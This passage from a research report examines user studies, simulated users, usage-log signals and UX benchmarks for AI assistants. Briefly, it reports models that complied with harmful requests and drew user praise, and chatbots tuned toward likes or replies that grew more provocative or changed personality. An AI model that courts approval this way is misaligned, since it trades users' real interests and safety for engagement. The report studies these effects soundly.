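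An exam question supplies the important symptoms and a short list of answers. The participants had to pick out the symptoms themselves and then recognise the right answer among several suggestions, and most of the loss in performance occurred at these two steps. A better exam score shows only that the model has more medical knowledge, but gaps in the model's knowledge were not what held these users back.

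### Objections to the medical study

The most obvious objection is that the models are old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's current models are much better at health questions and that it has phased out the OpenAI model in the study. Current models are surely better, but the tested models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly have raised that figure. Newer models might help more by asking better questions and giving clearer advice.

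The participants were also acting out scenarios, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out in the same article that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts without having to read it in a description. Acting could well have lowered the absolute figures, but it explains less well why people with a model named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, who acted out the same scenarios.

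Pay may also have contributed to the 60-point gap, since participants received only £2.25 and may not have tried hard. In ChatBench's pilots, a bonus for right answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Those pilots used small groups and different tasks, but they give no reason to think that pay explains the gap.

### Simulated users as substitutes for people

Simulating users with a language model costs much less than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, told it to use plain language and no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

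The simulated patients also behaved far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing care and no higher at naming conditions. These estimates are uncertain because there were ten scenarios per model, but they don't support using the simulation to predict human results.

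Chang and colleagues got a similar result when they used GPT-4o in place of a human user. The table shows how strongly the predictions of three methods correlated with people's accuracy on individual questions.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, no special training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

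The untrained simulated user was worse than having no simulated user, mainly because it rarely made the mistakes that people make. Training it on conversations about 237 of the questions helped on the other 159. For Llama, though, the trained simulated user was barely better than the free-text score, which takes much less work to obtain.

Larger comparisons also found differences between simulated users and people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people and 31 different simulated users work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and were seldom ambiguous or frustrated, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India,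 Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Switching the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, a larger change than many updates produce.

The best result for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 real conversations in which people were tutored in maths or wrote documents with an assistant. When the simulated users had profiles of real people, including their background and writing style, the simulated users' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. That is useful for an early comparison of assistants, but it leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained.

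This especially affects tests of clarifying questions. The rule for when to ask depends on u, the chance of a useful reply. If a simulated user always supplies the missing detail, u is close to 1 and asking looks more valuable than it is. ClarifyMT-Bench includes unhelpful users, but its designers chose the proportion. A tester can estimate u from a few hundred real conversations and then instruct the simulated user to be vague or silent as often as real users are.

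### Trials with newer models

People did benefit from using models in several later trials, though usually by less than the model's own ability would suggest. The clearest evidence on successive models comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or none. Experts graded the work from 0 to 7. On analytical tasks, people averaged 4.34 with a model and 3.52 without one.

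People's grades didn't rise further with better models, staying near 4.35 whichever model they used. Grades for the models' own work rose steadily with the computing power used to train them, from below 4 to above 6. People improved on the weakest models' work but made the strongest models' work worse. People did get faster, by about 8% for each year of model progress.

Merali concludes that users settle for work that is good enough. But a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so they had a strong reason to hand in the better work if they recognised it. The grades don't show whether quality was lost through what people typed or how they edited the replies. A tester would have had to measure both time and quality to see that newer models saved people time but that their higher quality went unused.

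Doctors show the same pattern with a much more recent model. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans for six cases each. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked, in random order. Appropriate steps raised a plan's score, and harmful or missing steps lowered it according to how serious they were. Plans written with GPT-5.4 scored higher than those written with conventional resources, but lower than those many AI systems produced alone.

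The physicians exchanged messages with GPT-5.4 only 1.8 times per case on average and often left out good suggestions it had made. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. Experts using a strong model therefore also fail to take up some of its advice, as Bean and colleagues found among the public. The gap was even larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't, but the physicians chose whether to use it, so that comparison is not randomized.

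Medical students benefited most. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge a suggested diagnosis. A model can also help more with a rare disease than with the common conditions in Bean and colleagues' scenarios, as those researchers had suggested it might.

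Skill at using a model is partly separate from knowledge of the subject. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work by Riedl and Weidmann in which the ability to solve problems with AI was statistically distinct from the ability to solve them alone. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but no better alone. Practice may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, reports that people and AI together don't, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. Results tended to be better when people found out whether their decisions had been right. Participants who do one or two medical scenarios have little chance to learn when to trust a model, so regular users may do better.

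There is less evidence about the general public's use of newer models. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which patients discussed their own symptoms, which answers the objection that participants were only acting. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety criteria set beforehand. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot helped.

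*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used written cases, without human users, to test the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. People using it could do better or worse than it did alone. No one seems to have published a repeat of Bean and colleagues' trial with 2026 models, although Newsmax reports that the team plans further studies in other countries and over time.

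### Separating wording from missing information

None of these trials randomly varied how people worded their messages, so they don't show how many wrong answers a different wording would have prevented. Most of what Chang and colleagues call ambiguity is underspecification in this report's terms, because users left out facts. Neither they nor Bean and colleagues counted how often a message had two reasonable readings.

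Wu and colleagues came closest to varying the input alone. Specialists approved ten altered versions of each of 100 cases. An alteration might be an extra item of medical history that shouldn't affect the treatment. Every AI system tested did worse on the altered versions. But the changes added or altered details instead of rephrasing them. The physicians also worked only on the original cases, so it isn't known whether their plans would have been worse on the altered ones too.

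Saved conversations make a more direct test possible. The tester takes users' real first messages and sends three versions of each to the model several times:

| Version of the first message | What a difference from the original would show |
|---|---|
| The original, repeated | Chance |
| A paraphrase with exactly the same facts | Wording |
| The original with the missing facts added | Missing information |

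In the headache example, the paraphrase would change "terrible" to "worst ever" and still leave out the sudden onset. The third version would keep "terrible" and add the onset. If the model recommended hospital only for the third version, the missing fact would explain why it failed to do so for the others.

The conversations from ChatBench and from the medical trial are both public, so anyone could run this test on current models without recruiting new participants. The test would cover only the model's first reply, because what users wrote next depended on the reply they originally got. Testing whether a better first reply leads to a better decision would still require recruiting people and randomly assigning which reply each person sees.

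## What usage logs and ratings show about user experience

A user study can show whether people end up with the right answer, but it covers a few hundred people doing tasks that researchers chose. A company that runs an assistant also has logs of what its users did after each reply. These logs cover a huge number of real questions but rarely record the right answer or what the user wanted, so almost every signal in them has more than one explanation.

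### What each signal can mean

| Signal | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Like or dislike | A reaction strong enough to make the user click | Few users click, and some like a wrong answer |
| Repeated or rephrased question | The user still wants something | The user may be refining a good answer or asking something new |
| Complaint | What the user thinks went wrong | Most dissatisfied users don't complain |
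| Abandoned chat | The user stopped | People also stop when they have what they came for |
| Side-by-side vote | Which of two answers the voter prefers | Ordinary users see only one answer, and voters can miss errors |
| Survey | How satisfied the people who reply are | They may differ from the people who ignore it |

Dislike clicks are rarer than other signs of a poor user experience. For *UXBench*, researchers from Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant and found only 65 dislikes. Their software also counted 10,337 repeated questions, 4,773 rephrasings, 199 complaints, 187 dismissals and 756 "skims", in which the user sent the next message within 30 seconds and spent less than 0.15 seconds per character on the reply. To find repeats and rephrasings, the software looked for questions that shared most of their words with the previous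 one, and a language model then checked the matches.

Likes can also reflect a model's manner more than its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of three chatbot versions, two of them trained to attract "Love" reactions. The more strongly trained version got 28% more of these reactions than the ordinary one. The training mainly changed the model's personality, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users sometimes praised a model for going along with a harmful request.

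Long conversations don't reliably indicate satisfaction. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), a chatbot tuned to get replies from users produced more controversial messages than one tuned to any other signal, possibly because people reply to provocation.

Users' votes can change over time even when the models don't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracks votes on pairs of unchanged models. On English prompts, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, against an average of 17%. The paper attributes this to users' rising standards. Testers should therefore collect votes on the old and new versions during the same weeks, because comparing this month's votes with last year's could make a better model look worse.

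Star ratings cover only the conversations that users choose to rate. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service agent, defines satisfaction as the share of rated conversations that received four or five stars. If mainly delighted and angry customers leave ratings, that share is a poor measure of everyone else's satisfaction. Asking a random sample of users one question, and reporting how many answered, gives a more useful figure.

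### Telling dissatisfaction from a changed question

Users may rephrase a question because the model mishandled their first wording, but they also rephrase when things are going well, so rephrasing alone doesn't show that a model is sensitive to wording. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) compared two ways of using Adobe Express, a design program. The rephrasing rate was 33.1% when people searched a gallery of templates and 44.4% when they used the chat assistant. Gallery users who rephrase usually want different search results, while chat users often want to change a design already on the screen, as in "make it bluer". Liang and colleagues infer this because few chat prompts triggered a search, but they don't report how many rephrasings were of each kind.

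The same logs overstate how often users abandon chats. They show 59.5% of chats as abandoned, but some of these succeeded, because a user who leaves the chat and then exports a finished design starts a new session. The share of chats that led to a "meaningful action" was 7.6% or 40.5%, depending on which actions the researchers counted.

Suppose a user asks "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" and the model replies "16 November 2001." The user's next message could mean several things.

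| Next message | Same question? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "What date did the first Harry Potter film come out?" | Yes | The user doubts the answer or overlooked it |
| "I meant the London premiere" | Yes, with a missing detail | The model chose the wrong reading |
| "When did the second Harry Potter film come out?" | No | The user has the answer and has moved on |
| "Put that in a sentence for my essay" | No | The user is making use of the answer |

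Software that looks for shared words would flag the question about the second film, which differs from the original by one word, and miss the message about the premiere. Language models do better than word matching but still make many mistakes. Liu and colleagues labelled the user messages in 109 real conversations as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback (including rephrasing), or no feedback. Two of the researchers agreed only fairly well on these labels (kappa = 0.60). GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages the researchers had marked as feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct.

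A study could separate the explanations in three steps:

1. People read a random sample of consecutive messages, including pairs that the software didn't flag. They record whether the second message asks for the same thing and whether the first reply had already supplied it.
2. The product asks a small random share of users, just after they send a second message, whether the last answer missed what they wanted or whether they now want something else. Their replies show how often the readers guessed correctly.
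3. The tester sends both of the user's messages to the model several times each, as in the test of saved conversations described earlier, to separate the effects of wording, missing facts and chance.

### UXBench

*UXBench*, published in June 2026, draws on more than 70,000 interactions with the assistant from users who had agreed to let the company use their logs for research. It has three tasks.

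| Task | Test cases | What the model has to do | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UX Judge | 1,000 replies with positive feedback and 1,000 with negative | Predict whether the user was satisfied | Claude Opus 4.7, 75.3% correct |
| UX Eval | 4,900 questions to which an earlier reply got negative feedback | Write a new reply | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.1% rated good |
| UX Recovery | 500 complaints | Reply to the complaint | Claude Opus 4.6, 12.8% rated good |

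All 26 general models predicted positive feedback too often on the first task. DeepSeek V3 recognised 99.7% of the replies with positive feedback but only 11.6% of those with negative feedback. Three people with customer service experience judged 50 cases each and got 66%, 68% and 74% right, so even people find it hard to predict users' reactions from a transcript.

In the other two tasks, a reward model, which is trained to score replies, rated the new replies, and no user saw them. The researchers trained it on about 17,000 replies that users had liked or disliked. It scores each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or above counts as good. On UX Judge it was right 77.2% of the time, only slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7, but its errors were better balanced. It correctly classified 82.1% of the positive cases and 72.4% of the negative ones.

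Its scores on the other tasks are hard to interpret as shares of satisfied users. A judge that recognises 72.4% of bad replies passes the other 27.6%, so a model that wrote only bad replies should still score about 28%. But GPT-5 mini scored 24.0% on UX Eval, and no model reached 13% on UX Recovery. The reward model must therefore be much stricter on these tasks than on the one used to check it. Comparisons between models are safer to rely on than the percentages themselves. In a small check with 30 pairs of replies, five people preferred the reply that the reward model had rated good over the one it had rated bad 83.3% of the time on average.

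Newer models tended to do better on UX Eval. Among 16 models, the rank correlation between release date and score was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.85), so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. Without the smaller, cheaper models, the correlation was 0.48 and no longer statistically significant.

One company's newer models did not always score higher than its older ones. GPT-5 scored 34.7%, GPT-5.1 37.1%, GPT-5.2 30.8% and GPT-5.5 41.2%. With 4,900 questions, the drop of 6.3 points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is far too large to come from the choice of questions, but it may reflect how this reward model scores replies. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies, GPT-5.1 scored 85.3% and GPT-5.2 84.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also put them within a point of each other. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, it gave its own replies 78.3% and those of GPT-5.1 70.0%. Because the result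 depends on the judge, a company has to ask its users to find out whether an update pleased them.

All of the benchmark's questions come from one Chinese assistant, and UX Eval uses questions chosen because an earlier reply had failed. A new model could do well on UX Eval and still handle ordinary questions worse than the old one did. The selection also makes the test much harder. The same reward model gave nine models an average of 84.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult English prompts, and 45.9% on UX Eval. Each model wrote only one reply per question, so the test can't show whether users would have rephrased or given up.

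A model with a perfect score on rewording tests would still draw many of the recorded complaints. Among the 1,000 replies with negative feedback in UX Judge, 34.3% were too long or repetitive, 24.8% left the task incomplete and 11.0% contained a factual error. *WildFeedback* (2024), which studied a different collection of chats, attributes a larger share of dissatisfaction, 18.55%, to factual errors.

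### What UXBench Pro adds

*UXBench Pro*, published in October 2026, tests whether general models can judge user experience if they know something about the user. One part contains 800 pairs of replies from real sessions, with a record of which reply the user preferred. Without information about the user, 18 general models picked the preferred reply in 55% to 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model trained on users' behaviour picked it in 76.9%, and ten people averaged 82.7%.

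The researchers then added a short profile of the user with seven items, including age group, education, how heavily the person used AI and how readily they gave feedback. The profile raised the reward model's accuracy to 81.9% and helped 17 of the 18 general models. Nearly all the improvement came on pairs in which the better reply suited the user's preferred style, where accuracy rose by an average of 10.7 points. The profile didn't help the judges recognise what the user needed. A tester who uses a general model to judge satisfaction therefore has reason to be especially wary of its judgments on length and tone.

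The reward model's lead over the general models may be partly an artefact of how it was trained and tested. Its training data came from cases where a user had asked for a replacement reply, and the researchers assumed the replacement was better. Some of the 800 test pairs came from the same kind of case, so the model may have scored well partly by recognising which reply was the replacement.

Giving the profile to the assistant helped less than giving it to the judge. Seven assistants answered each question with and without the profile, and a judge familiar with the user preferred the reply written without it in 54.8% of comparisons. The profile made almost no difference at the start of a conversation but made replies worse later, when earlier messages already showed what the user wanted. GPT-5.5 was the exception and did better with the profile for every type of user. It was also the only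 assistant that didn't generally shorten its replies when given the profile.

### How people react to clarifying questions

Clarifying questions can make an assistant both faster to use and more pleasant. The best-known example is Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, who trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose replies that make the rest of a conversation go well. GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation from each candidate reply. Software then scored the result:

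Conversation score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

The training favoured replies with a high average score over these continuations. A question adds nothing to the score by itself, but it can raise the score if the user's answer leads to a better result.

The researchers then asked 201 crowd workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant. Each person used ordinary Llama, Llama instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with ordinary Llama and spent 10.4% less time. Those who used the trained model rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 56.9% of them gave a rating of at least 9, compared with 39.3% for ordinary Llama.

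The model that was only instructed to ask questions was less successful. The trained model saved 15.6% of the time people spent with it, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Some people also complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, training increased needless questions as well as useful ones. A version of the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o.

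Participants in the study rated their own documents, so the ratings don't show whether other readers would have found the documents better. Participants also had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the study couldn't measure any benefit from stopping sooner.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how an assistant's questions affect users' own checking of its recommendations. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options. Everyone saw one correct recommendation and two that broke a requirement. In one case, the user needed the lock within a week and said they would install it themselves, but the assistant recommended a self-installation lock that would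 take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading each recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. People who had answered questions were more willing to accept recommendations, whether correct or faulty, but about as good at telling the two apart. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was 24 points, compared with 22 in the other group. They were most likely to miss a fault when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of these faulty recommendations,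 compared with 43% of the others.

Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because these recommendations matched people's stated preferences, and requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% to 11%. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a more personal answer, but it shows that satisfaction can rise while users miss more errors. The earlier rule for when to ask counts the user's time and annoyance as the downside of a question. This study suggests also counting the later mistakes that the user no longer catches.

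People rated the clarifying questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. But the researchers had picked the best of three candidate questions for each topic, and questions in a real product are often worse. Answering was also easy because people only had to choose between two options.

The form and timing of a question also matter. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) reports that specific questions improved users' experience of search more than less specific ones. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that someone looking at a page of search results can ignore a question and click on a link, while someone using a voice assistant may have to answer before getting any results. Users also tend to respond badly to a question after a failure. In UX Recovery, DeepSeek V3 relied on clarifying questions more than the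 other models did and tied for the lowest score. Other differences between the models may have contributed, but a user who has just complained probably wants the mistake fixed.

Together, these studies suggest that clarifying questions work best when the user can answer them in a few seconds and the answer visibly changes the result. A question is most likely to annoy users when it asks for something they have already said.

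### Comparing two versions with live users

To learn how results on rewording tests relate to user experience, a company could randomly assign users to two versions of a model that differ in wording sensitivity, then compare how often users rephrase, succeed and feel satisfied. No one seems to have published such an experiment for language models.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with Amazon's Alexa. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) used three months of logs to find failed requests and the rewordings that then worked. If many users followed "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons", the system learned to replace the first request with the second before Alexa interpreted it. The researchers counted a session as a failure if the user interrupted Alexa or if Alexa couldn't handle the last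 request. In a live randomized test, the rewrites reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Many of the failures came from misheard speech, which doesn't affect typed questions, and the researchers didn't ask users whether they were satisfied.

Search companies have also measured rephrasing in live tests. *AGR* (2026) reports a 0.69% drop in rephrased queries after an improvement to a search system, and interprets it as a sign that users were satisfied sooner. In *SERM* (2026), negative feedback fell by 1.21% and changed queries fell by 0.08%, while the share of users who came back within 14 days rose by 0.04%. All three measures improved, but by such different amounts that none could have substituted for the others. Neither test isolated sensitivity to wording. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a randomized test for every update of a chatbot, but these tests mainly measure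 how many people use the chatbot and how much.

A good design would start by measuring both versions on several wordings of real users' questions, with repeated runs to separate the effect of wording from chance. The versions' answers should be as similar as possible in length, tone and speed, because users react to all three. Each user should be randomly assigned to one version, so that nobody switches in the middle of a task. *AGR* first ran the same system in both groups for seven days, which shows whether the groups differed before any change. The software around the model also has to stay the same. *CARE* changed it between versions, so its results can't be credited to the model alone.

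The tester also needs to check outcomes directly. In a live test of a customer-service assistant reported in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the share of replies that sent a customer to a human agent fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, but the rate at which customers reached one hardly changed. A drop in rephrasing could be similarly misleading if users were giving up sooner. The tester should have people check a random sample of first and final answers, and should send a short survey to a random sample of users, whether or not they clicked anything.

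The result the tester should expect depends on the two versions' average accuracy. Suppose both answer 80% of questions correctly. The sensitive version answers every question correctly under 80% of its wordings, while the steady version answers 80% of the questions correctly under every wording and always gets the rest wrong. The table assumes that users notice every wrong answer and rephrase once.

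| | Sensitive version | Steady version |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 80% | 80% |
| Second answer right, after a wrong first answer | 80% | 0% |
| Right after at most one rephrasing | 96% | 80% |

Users of both versions would need to rephrase equally often, and the steady version would leave more of them without a right answer. Lower wording sensitivity helps these users only if it comes from getting more wordings right. If the steadier version is also more accurate, rephrasing should fall, but the test can't show how much of the benefit comes from steadiness itself. But users who can't recognise a wrong answer won't rephrase, so they gain nothing from the chance to try another wording.

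Such a test needs many users. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates that average p, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly:

Sessions per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

UXBench's 4,773 rephrasings in 40,000 sessions suggest that up to 12% of sessions contain one. A test would need about 16,000 sessions per group to detect a fall from 12% to 11%, and more if many of the sessions come from the same people. Detecting the same relative fall in dislikes, which start at 0.16%, would take about 1.4 million sessions per group. A large company could run either test, but a smaller one would do better to count rephrasings and have people read a sample of them.
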